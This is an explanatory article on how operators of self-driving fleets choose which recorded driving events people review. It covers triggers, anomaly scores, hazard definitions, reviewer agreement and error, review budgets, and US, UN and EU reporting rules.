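# Choosing which autonomous-vehicle events people review: anomaly detection under a limited labelling budget

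## What event triage is and why most driving is never reviewed

Event triage means ranking or filtering recordings from self-driving cars to decide which parts people review and in what order. An event is a short stretch of recording, usually a few seconds, that a system scores and a person judges as a single unit. Operators need triage because their cars record the whole time they drive, and nearly all of the recording is routine.

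One car can generate terabytes of data an hour, according to *SMc2f* (2026), a paper on searching driving logs for particular scenes, and most of it shows things like highway cruising or waiting at a traffic light. Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, estimate that a single fleet vehicle records dozens of hours of camera footage a week. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At even 24 hours per car, 4,000 cars would produce 96,000 hours of footage a week, and watching it all once at normal speed would take 2,400 people working 40 hours each.

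Very little of this driving is difficult. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo assembled a public dataset of rare, challenging scenes. Waymo ran an automated search over 6,391,012 miles of logs and found 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, that met its criteria. People then reviewed those miles and kept roughly 30%, or about 0.03% of the original driving. The 0.03% figure is at best a rough guide to how much driving is dangerous, because the criteria included construction zones and furniture lying in the road, which need not endanger anyone, and the reviewers saw only the miles that the search had picked out.

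### One event, from the log to its uses

Suppose a robotaxi brakes late for a cyclist who rides out from behind a parked van, and stops a metre short. This is a near-crash, an event with no contact in which someone had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash. The passenger doesn't complain, so the only record is in the car's log, among hours of uneventful driving.

The first step is to select candidate events, using deliberately crude rules. A trigger is a fixed rule for marking moments in a drive, such as a threshold that marks sharp braking. Triggers take little computation to run over every mile, but they also mark plenty of harmless driving. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023), Waymo's account of its own review process, reports that the company tunes its detection algorithms to miss as little as possible and relies on people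 to throw out the mistakes. Takeovers, when a driver takes control back from an automated system, can also supply candidates. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) screened 5,781 takeovers against a list of indicators, some of which picked out roughly the most extreme 2% of cases. People reviewed 749 of the takeovers (13%) by hand.

A model then scores the candidates. Some operators use an anomaly detector, which scores each event by how far it departs from normal driving and is usually trained without hazard labels. Others use a classifier trained on past reviews, or a vision-language model, which takes images or video with text and outputs text.

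*Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, uses daily. It sorts activations of automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars with human drivers, but the triage problem is much the same as for autonomous vehicles. At dawn the system collects the latest of the thousands of activations that occur each day. It turns each one into a record of the positions and speeds of up to 32 nearby road users and the car's own throttle, brake and steering. The model then labels the activation as correct, false (the car braked for no threat) or delayed (it braked too late). The whole process takes under an hour, and people need to check fewer than 100 events a day.

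Ranking sorts events by score. Reviewers start at the top and stop when they have used up the review budget, the number of events that people can label in a given period. Someone sees the cyclist only if the event ranks within that budget. Li Auto's analysts instead filter for activations that the model has labelled delayed or false, correct any wrong labels, and look for causes.

Reviewers use a written definition to decide whether an event is hazardous, meaning that harm occurred or could easily have occurred. Waymo splits this work into tiers. The first tier discards obvious false positives and passes everything else to more expert reviewers, and the last tier decides. Often the company reviews only a random sample of the candidate events and uses it to estimate the total number of hazardous ones.

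If the reviewer confirms the near-crash, engineers can look for the fault. Hao and colleagues describe one that could have caused it. An emergency-braking system has to track an object for some time before it will brake for it. If the tracking software loses the object and then picks it up under a new identity, the tracking time restarts from zero and the car brakes late.

The event can also become training data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle in which the company generates better alternatives to a flagged piece of poor driving, trains the driving model on them, and tests the new version in simulation before it goes on the road.

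The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes within five days of learning of them, if automated driving was in use at the time or in the 30 seconds before. The rule covers crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. The cyclist's near-crash meets none of those conditions, so it may only come to light through the company's own triage.

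A fault can lead to a formal filing even when nobody has crashed. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their warning signals on. Waymo released corrected software between 5 and 17 November, and its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents.

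### Recorded events and live monitors

Triage works on driving that has already happened, whereas a runtime monitor works while the car is moving and can change what it does next. Waymo runs both, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). An onboard validation layer checks every path the driving software proposes and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Separately, a model called the Critic searches the millions of miles the fleet drives each week for undesirable driving, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases.

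Triage can tolerate more false alarms than the onboard layer, because a false alarm in triage takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, whereas one onboard may brake the car in traffic for no reason. Triage can also use slower models. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control, but they can still run overnight on a log. An offline model can also use what happened after the decision it is judging. Li Auto's classifier takes in a window of time centred on the moment the brakes engaged, so half of its evidence comes from after that moment.

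In their survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) draw the same line between online and offline detection, but note that online methods can also reduce how much data a car collects by concentrating on the interesting parts. A rule that does this runs in the car, but it belongs with triage because its output is a saved recording. It is easy to overlook because no later step can recover what the car never saved.

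### Unusual driving and dangerous driving

An anomalous event is one that departs from normal driving, but many such events are harmless. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of a strange object far from anywhere the car could drive. A detector that scores unfamiliarity may rank such an event near the top of the list, and reviewing it wastes part of the labelling budget.

The school buses are an example of the reverse. A car that slows a little, steers round a stopped bus and carries on can leave a log with gentle braking, ordinary steering and wide gaps to everything around it. The danger is that a child might be crossing, and a detector that looks only at motion has little evidence of that. NHTSA's recall report lists no collisions, yet the Austin school district had documented 19 instances of what it described as illegal and dangerous passing (Michigan Public, 2025). The federal investigation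 began after a news story. Danger can also come from a rare combination of ordinary readings, such as the high speed, low visibility and sharp turn that Rahmani and colleagues mention.

Operators use anomaly detectors because hazards are too rare to label enough of them to train a supervised model. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026) trained a model on freeway traffic to predict the next 2.5 seconds of each scene from the previous 2.5. The further the real vehicles strayed from the prediction, the higher the anomaly score. They caution that these errors mark departures from learned normal behaviour and are not definitive risk labels. An anomaly score of 0.9, for example, does not mean a 90% chance of danger.

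### The arithmetic of rare hazards

A hypothetical fleet records 100,000 events a month. Of these, 100 are hazardous, but nobody knows which, and the operator can review only 2,000 events. The base rate, the share of all events that are hazardous, is 0.1%.

If the reviewers pick their 2,000 events at random, they will find about 2 of the hazards and miss the other 98. Missed hazards include both dangerous events that never reach a reviewer and those that a reviewer judges harmless. The other 1,998 events they review are false alarms, meaning harmless events sent to review.

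A detector that catches 90% of the hazardous events and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would flag 90 hazardous events and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. That is 5,085 flagged events, more than two and a half times the budget, and only 1.8% of them are hazardous.

That 1.8% is the detector's precision, the share of flagged events that are hazardous. Its recall, the share of all hazardous events that it flags, is 90%. Reviewers can't open every flag, so the operator should care more about recall at budget. This is the share of all hazardous events that reviewers find within their 2,000 reviews, and it depends on which flags they open.

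| Events reviewed (illustrative fleet) | Reviews | Hazards found | Precision | Share of all hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random events | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Every flag | 5,085 | 90 | 1.8% | 90% |
| A random 2,000 of the flags | 2,000 | 35 | 1.8% | 35% |
| The top 2,000 flags, if every flagged hazard ranks among them | 2,000 | 90 | 4.5% | 90% |

A good ranking raises the number of hazards found here from 35 to 90. Even choosing at random among the events flagged by a mediocre detector works far better than random review. The table assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, which is optimistic. Hao and colleagues estimate that about 1% of the activations that people had labelled correct were really delayed or false. Correct activations outnumbered delayed and false ones combined by about 25 to 1, so on these figures roughly one in five faulty activations had been mislabelled as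 correct.

The low precision comes from the base rate. If $p$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of harmless events that the detector flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

A detector with $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$ has a precision of 95% on a test set in which half the events are hazardous, but 1.8% in the fleet. Reducing its flags to 2,000 while still catching the same 90 hazards would require lowering its error rate on harmless events from 5% to about 1.9%.

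Hao and colleagues report a precision of 60.1% for delayed activations at 90% recall, on data with about one delayed activation for every 50 correct ones. These figures imply that their model wrongly flagged about 1.2% of the other events. If its recall and false-positive rate carried over to the invented fleet, where hazards are nearly twenty times rarer, precision would drop to about 7%, with 90 hazards among some 1,260 flags. The budget would easily cover reviewing that many flags, so a system with 7% precision can still be usable.

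Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked events that are hazardous. If 30 of the top 200 events are hazardous, precision at 200 is 15%. When k exceeds the total number of hazardous events, precision at k cannot reach 100%. If the fleet's data contains only 100 hazardous events, precision at 2,000 cannot exceed 5%, even with a perfect detector.

Average precision avoids choosing a k. Go down the list, note the precision at each position where a hazardous event appears, and average those values. Pavuluri and colleagues write it as

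$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \text{Precision@}k \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{event } k \text{ is hazardous}],$$

where $N$ is the number of events, $P$ is the number of hazardous ones, and the last factor is 1 for a hazardous event and 0 otherwise. (Their own positives are clips worth a reviewer's time, a looser category.) If a list of ten events has its two hazardous ones in first and fourth place, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75.

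A random order scores about the base rate, because any stretch of a shuffled list contains hazards in roughly the same proportion as the whole list. In the invented fleet, that is about 0.001. Random orders of short lists score somewhat higher. For a benchmark of 83 clips with 20 positives, the base rate is 0.24, but random orders average about 0.28. Pavuluri and colleagues tested a label-free score on such a set, and it reached 0.29, barely better than chance. In the invented fleet, 0.29 would be hundreds of times better than chance.

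## Decide what counts as a hazardous event and get consistent labels

The invented fleet's count of 100 hazardous events a month depends on how the team defines a hazard. It might be two or three if the team counted only crashes, or several hundred if it counted every needless risk. The base rate, precision and recall all change with the definition, so a team has to write one down before it can measure them.

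### Five possible definitions

A team can choose among at least five definitions of a hazardous event, and these definitions classify fairly ordinary events differently. The table applies each one to five invented cases.

| Event | Crash | Near-crash | Violation by the robotaxi | Needless risk to others | Worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another driver runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi | yes | no | no | no | yes |
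| The robotaxi stops a metre short of a cyclist who rode out from behind a van | no | yes | no | only if it passed the van too fast | yes |
| The robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus with no child nearby | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The robotaxi overtakes a cyclist with very little room, and the cyclist rides on | no | no | depends on local law | yes | yes |
| The robotaxi steers round a sofa in the road in good time | no | no | no | no | yes |

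Crashes are the easiest hazardous events to agree on. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A vehicle is also involved if its steering or braking allegedly contributed to someone else's impact. A robotaxi that swerves and sends another car into a lamp post is therefore involved in a crash even if it touches nothing, and a search for jolts in its own log won't find the event. But crashes are few, and the harm has already happened.

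Near-crashes give a team more events to learn from, but an event counts as one only if somebody reacts. The cyclist's case counts because the car braked hard. A robotaxi that passes a school bus at a steady speed doesn't count, because nobody had to brake or swerve.

Labelling traffic violations captures hazards that crash labels miss, including the incidents reported in two recent NHTSA cases. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the previous year's software fix had stopped them passing school buses, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. A month earlier, NHTSA had opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI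 Resume* (2026) lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. The agency had not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

Violations alone make a poor definition, though. They include a wheel over the line on an empty road and leave out legal but reckless driving, such as passing a parked van at the speed limit when a cyclist could be behind it.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, base their definition on needless risk. They compare the path proposed by a planner (the software that decides where the car goes) with the path an expert driver took, and count the planner's path as unsafe if it adds a threat. Their 32 kinds of threat come from California's driver handbook and include possible future risks as well as immediate ones. Under this broad definition, 65% of one planner's paths and 51% of another's added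 at least one threat in 151 scenes drawn from a collection of hard cases. The percentages don't carry over to a fleet's ordinary driving, because the scenes were unusually difficult and nobody drove the proposed paths.

A broad definition can also penalise assertive but competent driving. *The Case for Negative Data* (Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with three labels. An action is "unsafe" if it would probably lead to a collision, a rule violation or a hazardous interaction. It is "safe" if it is legal and physically safe but a reasonable driver wouldn't choose it, and "reasonable" if such a driver probably would. Human annotators labelled 1,275 pairs of scenes and actions this way. Reviewers can use the "safe" label for timid or awkward driving, such as waiting far too long at an empty junction, that they might otherwise mark as dangerous.

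"Worth reviewing" is the loosest definition, and Pavuluri and colleagues used it for their positive clips. It suits a team collecting training data, but it can't support a claim about safety because it counts the sofa and the cyclist equally.

A team can use more than one of these. Reviewers can answer separate yes-or-no questions about contact, evasive manoeuvres, violations and needless risk, and the team can then apply its main definition, that harm occurred or could easily have occurred. If that definition changes later, most of the old labels will still be usable.

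Severity works better as two grades, one for what happened and one for what could easily have happened. American police forms grade outcomes on a five-letter scale from K (killed) to O (no apparent injury). ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, grades potential harm from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive). A robotaxi that passes a school bus without incident would get the lowest grade for outcome and probably the highest for potential. The potential grade needs a written limit, because reviewers could imagine a fatal version of almost any lane change. One option is to let reviewers change only one detail of the event, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a driver reacting one second later.

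### The legal minimum in late 2026

Federal rules in the United States require companies to report certain crashes, but not near-crashes or traffic violations. The current version of NHTSA's order, in force since 16 June 2025, sets two reporting deadlines. States can require more reporting. Since July 2026, California's AB 1777 has required companies to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles any police notice they receive of a traffic violation by one of their autonomous vehicles.

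| Report due | Crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems |
|---|---|
| Within five days of the company learning of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a vulnerable road user, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing |
| By the 15th of the following month | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000; cheaper ones if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object |
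| No report | Minor knocks in which another vehicle hit the automated one and the damage is $1,000 or less |

Under the order, the five-day reporting period starts when a company has notice of a crash, which means when it receives information about the crash from any source, including the vehicle's own reports, the news or a customer, even if it hasn't verified the facts. A suspected contact therefore shouldn't be left in a monthly review queue. Late reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day.

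NHTSA confirmed in May 2026 that it would keep the order in its current form. Some respondents to its consultation wanted wider reporting. NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that requiring near-miss reports would increase the burden on industry, and that reports of minor "fender benders" are less likely to be useful. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It can also investigate events without a crash, as it did with the school buses. It often learns of these events from complaints and the media.

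The United Nations has gone further, though its rules aren't in force yet. On 24 June 2026 its forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, which require manufacturers to monitor vehicles continuously in service and report what they find (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation, numbered 185, on 30 July. They will have adopted it unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object within six months, so the earliest they could adopt it is late January 2027. The United States is not a party to that agreement.

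The list of events manufacturers will report may also change. On 2 October 2026 the European Commission proposed refining the UN's classes of occurrence with objective, measurable criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

The EU already has its own binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, provides for manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use to the authorities that approved them. The EU amended these rules in March 2026, mainly to add provisions for automated valet parking and to lift the limit on how many vehicles a manufacturer can have approved (Connected Automated Driving, *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment*, 2026).

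### The question, the clip and the time it takes

Sun and colleagues, from Chinese research institutes, tested their question on scenes from Waymo's public dataset of rare, difficult driving. They kept 151 scenes in which the near future was fairly clear, the expert did more than hold a constant speed, and the camera calibration was good enough to draw paths accurately. Annotators saw three front and three rear camera images with the two paths to compare, and could replay the previous second and magnify details. They then answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the planner's path added a threat.

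An answer took about 5.3 seconds on average, though the paper's chart of labelling times gives a mean of 6.9 seconds and a median of 4.9. At 5.3 seconds each, the invented fleet's 2,000 reviews would take under three hours, but that is too low a figure to plan with. Sun and colleagues had removed the least clear scenes, and their annotators answered only one question, with an expert's path to compare against. Someone reviewing a recorded event has to work out who did what, and often has to grade severity as well. Assuming three minutes per event, the 2,000 reviews would take 100 hours.

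Without an expert's path for comparison, the reviewer needs another standard, which can be a written question such as "Did anyone come to harm, or would they have if one person had acted slightly differently or a second later?" A separate question can cover whether a careful driver would have avoided the situation. Reviewers should be allowed to answer "can't tell", and those events should go to a second reviewer. If they are counted as harmless, hazards with poor footage will be missing from the record.

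The clip has to begin before the cause. Ten seconds before the event and five after would probably be enough for the cyclist example, where the reviewer needs to see the van and whether the car slowed for it. That could be too short for a school bus, because Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past, so reviewers need a way to extend the clip. They also need moving video, because outside annotators in Sun's study had trouble imagining motion from paths drawn over images.

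Sun and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no question gives more consistent results than a score, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. The Waymo dataset includes a rating out of 10 for each path, based on human judgments, yet annotators judged that 40% of the paths in the highest-rated band added a threat. The researchers also reasoned that if a measure captures how hard a scene is, two different planners should do badly on the same scenes. The worst tenth of scenes by rating overlapped by only 25% between two planners, whereas the scenes that annotators marked as threats overlapped by 73%. But the annotators had marked roughly half of all scenes, and sets that large overlap a good deal by chance. When the researchers took the worst half by rating, the overlap was 70%.

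### Agreement between reviewers

Three of the five annotators worked on the project. They agreed on 79% of the scenes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the share of pairs of answers that match and $P_e$ is the share that would match by chance. The two figures fit together if the 79% counts scenes on which all three gave the same answer. One pair in three still matches on the remaining 21%, so $P_o$ is about 0.86, and a kappa of 0.71 then implies a $P_e$ of about 0.52. The calculation leaves out scenes that annotators marked as unsure, which makes agreement look better than it would in a queue where every event needs a decision.

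Raw agreement is a poor measure of label consistency when hazards are rare. Suppose two reviewers in the invented fleet read the same 2,000 events, and each marks 40 as hazardous, with none in common. They agree on 96% of events, but kappa is slightly below zero. A team should report kappa along with a simpler number, the share of events marked hazardous by at least one reviewer that both marked, which is zero here.

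Worked examples seem to improve agreement. Only one of the three project annotators knew the full list of threats and the logic behind the labels. The other two produced noisier labels at first, close to those of the two outsiders. The gap shrank substantially after the written guidance gained more examples, including some showing when to count a possible future risk and when to answer "not sure". This is weak evidence because the paper gives no agreement figures from before the change, and the annotators were also getting more practice. The outsiders never received the same training, so it is unclear whether examples would have been enough for them.

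The remaining disagreements had two causes. Some annotators assumed a road was one-way or had no oncoming traffic, so they saw no danger in a path that drifted left. Others missed a small drift towards traffic cones or a double yellow line because they hadn't used the magnifier. A clearer rule or a map can settle the first kind of disagreement, and better tools and a second reviewer can help catch missed details.

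Discarding disputed events makes the problem look easier than it is. Sun and colleagues trained a small model to predict the labels, and it was right on 72% to 83% of its test cases. When they removed the cases the three annotators disagreed on, it was right on all the rest. A detector tested only on undisputed events will get a similar boost in measured accuracy.

### Rare hazards are easier to miss

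People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for objects. Participants missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

The effect also appears in trained professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. The two settings also differed in other ways, since the later readings had no consequences for patients.

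People also miss road hazards more often when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined 48 people's ratings of how dangerous the hazards in road videos looked with results from an earlier experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, which had shown the same videos with hazards at different rates. People detected the more dangerous-looking hazards more easily, but rarity hurt detection by a similar amount at every level of danger, so a team can't assume that reviewers will catch an event just because it is dangerous. The effect was large and consistent only when participants were told whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, it was not statistically significant for the most dangerous hazards. Fleet reviewers may seldom learn whether they were right, so the effect on them could be smaller,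 though the radiologists got little immediate feedback either.

Triage helps here by making hazards more common in the queue. In the invented fleet, a good ranking raises the share of hazards among the events reviewers see from 0.1% to 4.5%, which is still low. If reviewers missed 30% of the 90 hazards in the queue, they would pass 27 as harmless, compared with the 10 the detector failed to flag. If they missed 12%, they would pass about 11. Hazards also become rarer as reviewers work down a ranked list. Shuffling each batch keeps the rate steady, and hiding the scores stops reviewers from relying on them.

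Fatigue is a separate problem. Mackworth (1948), in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it is the usual argument for short shifts and for rotating reviewers between tasks.

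### What reduces reviewer error

Seeded hazards have the best experimental support. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that when targets were rare, people were more reluctant to say one was present, though they could tell targets from other objects about as well. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short bursts of practice with common targets and full feedback worked. People then kept to a better standard while targets were rare and they got no feedback. A team could copy this by opening each shift with a short batch in which half the events are known hazards, then showing the answers. The evidence comes from laboratory searches of still images, so the benefit for driving video is plausible but uncertain.

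A team can also mix known hazards into the normal queue, without telling reviewers which they are, to measure how many they miss. If reviewers marked 12 of 50 such events in the fleet's monthly queue as harmless, the estimated miss rate would be 24%, with a plausible range of about 14% to 37%. The 50 events would use 2.5% of the budget. They have to look like current footage and include difficult cases, or the estimated miss rate will be too low. The team also has to exclude them from the month's hazard count.

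The evidence for rotation is weaker. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips et al., 2016) reports a trial covering about 1.2 million women in England. Two people read each batch of mammograms, and in half the batches they read in different orders so that they wouldn't both be tired for the same cases. This made no significant difference to the number of cancers found. The trial didn't test breaks or shorter shifts, which cost little and may still be worth having.

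A second reader catches some of the hazards the first one misses. If each misses 30% of hazards and their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 9%. In practice the gain is smaller, because a hazard that is hard for one person to see is often hard for the next. The second reader shouldn't see the first one's answer, because that would make them more likely to agree with it.

In Waymo's tiered review, a hazard that the first tier discards gets no second look. Reviewing every event twice would fix that, but it would cut the invented fleet's coverage from 2,000 events to 1,000. Giving a second review only to events marked hazardous or unclear, plus a random tenth of the rest, takes fewer reviews. If reviewers mark 5% of events hazardous or unclear, 100 events take about 115 reviews, and the budget covers roughly 1,750 events. When the two reviewers disagree, a third decides, and the event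 can become a worked example in the written guidance.

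## Collect candidate events with triggers, takeovers and outside reports

Reviewers can only judge events that have already been extracted from the log. Triggers are the most systematic way to extract them, because they apply the same rule to every mile. Takeovers, requests for remote help and reports from people who saw the car add events that no threshold would catch.

### How a trigger cuts an event out of a log

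When a reading in the log, such as the car's deceleration, crosses a trigger's threshold, the software stores a flag (a note of the car and the time) and saves a clip of the recording around that time. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) is the best-documented example. It fitted 100 cars in the Washington, DC, area with cameras and sensors and recorded about two million miles of ordinary human driving. For each flag, reviewers watched 90 seconds of video, starting a minute before the flag.

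One emergency stop can cross a braking threshold several times if the driver eases off and brakes again. Unless the software merges crossings that are close together in time, the same stop will fill several places in the queue. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) covers a larger American study that followed about 3,400 drivers between 2010 and 2013. Most of its triggers merged crossings that fell within two seconds of each other.

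A trigger can run in the car, which then saves only the flagged stretches, or it can run later on a complete log. Dingus and colleagues recorded everything and chose their thresholds afterwards, because a threshold set too high in the car would have permanently lost events. SHRP 2 also recorded whole trips and collected about two petabytes of data. A robotaxi that generates one terabyte an hour would match that in 2,000 hours of driving, so a fleet of thousands probably can't keep everything. An operator can instead keep small signals such as speed, braking and the positions of nearby road users for every mile, and full camera and laser data only around flags. The operator can then search old driving with a new threshold, but the newly flagged events won't have video.

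### The usual triggers

Most triggers detect signs that someone had to react suddenly. Engineers measure braking in g, the acceleration due to gravity. A car that brakes at 0.6 g from 30 mph stops in about 15 metres and a little over two seconds. Yaw rate, the speed at which a car turns about its vertical axis, shows swerves. The two studies set their thresholds as follows.

| Trigger | 100-Car Study | SHRP 2 |
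|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 0.6 g, or 0.4 g if a collision with the vehicle ahead is also close | 0.65 g, or 0.3 g on freeways |
| Swerving | Yaw rate passes 4 degrees a second in both directions within 3 seconds, at 15 mph or more | Yaw rate passes 8 degrees a second in both directions within 0.75 seconds, at 30 mph or more |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.7 g | 0.75 g for at least 0.2 seconds |
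| Short time-to-collision, ahead | 4 seconds or less, combined with braking of at least 0.4 g | Not in the initial list |
| Short time-to-collision, behind | 2 seconds or less, with the follower within 50 feet and changing speed at more than 0.3 g | Not in the initial list |
| Sudden onset of braking | Not used | Braking force rises by more than 1 g per second for a full second |

Map data can make a trigger more selective, as SHRP 2's freeway rule shows. Braking at 0.3 g is common at city junctions but unusual on a freeway, so a trigger should flag it only on the freeway.

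A lane-departure trigger flags a car that drifts over a lane marking. It needs a camera that tracks the markings. *SynSHRP2* (2025), a dataset built from the SHRP 2 recordings, includes the distance from the car's centreline to the marking on each side, measured 30 times a second. When either distance falls below half the car's width, the car has reached that marking.

Triggers can also detect traffic violations. *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (2026) computed flags for speeding and red-light running, along with near misses and hard braking, from a public set of Waymo driving logs. Without triggers for violations, a robotaxi that smoothly passes a stopped school bus crosses none of the thresholds in the table.

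### Time-to-collision

Time-to-collision is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. It is a surrogate safety measure, a quantity computed from motion that stands in for crash risk. For one vehicle following another,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_f - v_l},$$

where $d$ is the gap between them, $v_f$ is the speed of the follower and $v_l$ is the speed of the vehicle in front. The formula applies only when the follower is faster.

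Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 15 metres per second is 30 metres behind a car doing 5. The gap is closing at 10 metres per second, so the time-to-collision is 3 seconds. To avoid the car in front, the robotaxi has to lose 10 metres per second of speed before it runs out of gap. If it brakes at once, the steady deceleration it needs is

$$a = \frac{(v_f - v_l)^2}{2d} = \frac{v_f - v_l}{2\,\text{TTC}} = \frac{10}{2 \times 3} \approx 1.7 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

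or about 0.17 g, which is gentle.

Now suppose the robotaxi approaches a stationary queue at 25 metres per second from 75 metres away. The time-to-collision is again 3 seconds, but the robotaxi must brake at 0.42 g to stop in time. Time-to-collision alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a vehicle has to brake, which is a good reason to combine it with braking force, as the 100-Car Study did.

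A late reaction widens the difference. If the robotaxi waits 1.5 seconds before braking, it needs 0.85 g to stop behind the queue, and every braking trigger in the table will flag the event. If it makes the same mistake behind the slow car, it needs only 0.34 g, which is below the 100-Car thresholds and, away from a freeway, below SHRP 2's too.

The formula also gives no value when a car follows five metres behind another at the same high speed, because the gap isn't closing. The same can happen when paths cross. Suppose a cyclist rides out 15 metres in front of a robotaxi travelling at 10 metres per second, which would reach the cyclist's path in 1.5 seconds. If the cyclist needs about one second to clear that path, the two aren't on course to collide and there is no time-to-collision to compute, even though the robotaxi would arrive only about half a second after the cyclist leaves. Post-encroachment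 time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving there, covers this case.

### What the 100-Car triggers found

The 100-Car Study used about 20 thresholds to flag possible events. Sudweeks (2015), in *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms*, reanalysed the results and gave counts for 11 of the triggers that add up to 143,790 flags. Of these, 11,518 (8%) were valid, meaning that a trained analyst watching the video confirmed an event. The valid flags covered 9,123 separate safety-relevant events, since several triggers often marked the same one. Sudweeks also gives a total of over 120,000 flags, but the percentages in that analysis are based on the itemised counts, so 143,790 is the better total to use.

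| Trigger (100-Car Study) | False alarms | Valid flags | False alarms per valid flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking or acceleration | 7,937 | 3,675 | 2 |
| Short time-to-collision, ahead | 25,536 | 5,371 | 5 |
| Sideways acceleration | 3,269 | 88 | 37 |
| Yaw rate | 84,648 | 1,651 | 51 |
| Lane markings (two triggers) | 2,415 | 10 | about 240 |
| All 11 triggers listed | 132,272 | 11,518 | 11 |

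The yaw-rate trigger is hard to drop, even though it produced 64% of all the false alarms and analysts had to watch 51 of them for each valid flag. It alone marked about 1,560 events, or 17% of the total, because those drivers had steered out of trouble without braking hard enough to set off the braking triggers. The lane-marking triggers are much easier to drop, since they led to about 2,400 wasted reviews for ten valid flags.

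Of the valid events, 68 were crashes, 760 were near-crashes, and the other 8,295 were critical incidents, in which someone had to avoid a crash but less urgently than in a near-crash. If only crashes and near-crashes count as hazardous, analysts found one hazardous event for every 174 flags.

Dingus and colleagues hoped that milder events could help estimate the rate of crashes, which are too rare to count reliably. Per mile driven, they recorded about 25 near-crashes and 440 incidents for each rear-end crash. The crash rate is uncertain because it is based on only 16 crashes, and the true rate could plausibly have been 50% lower or higher. They wrote that more data was needed to show whether the ratios were stable enough to predict anything.

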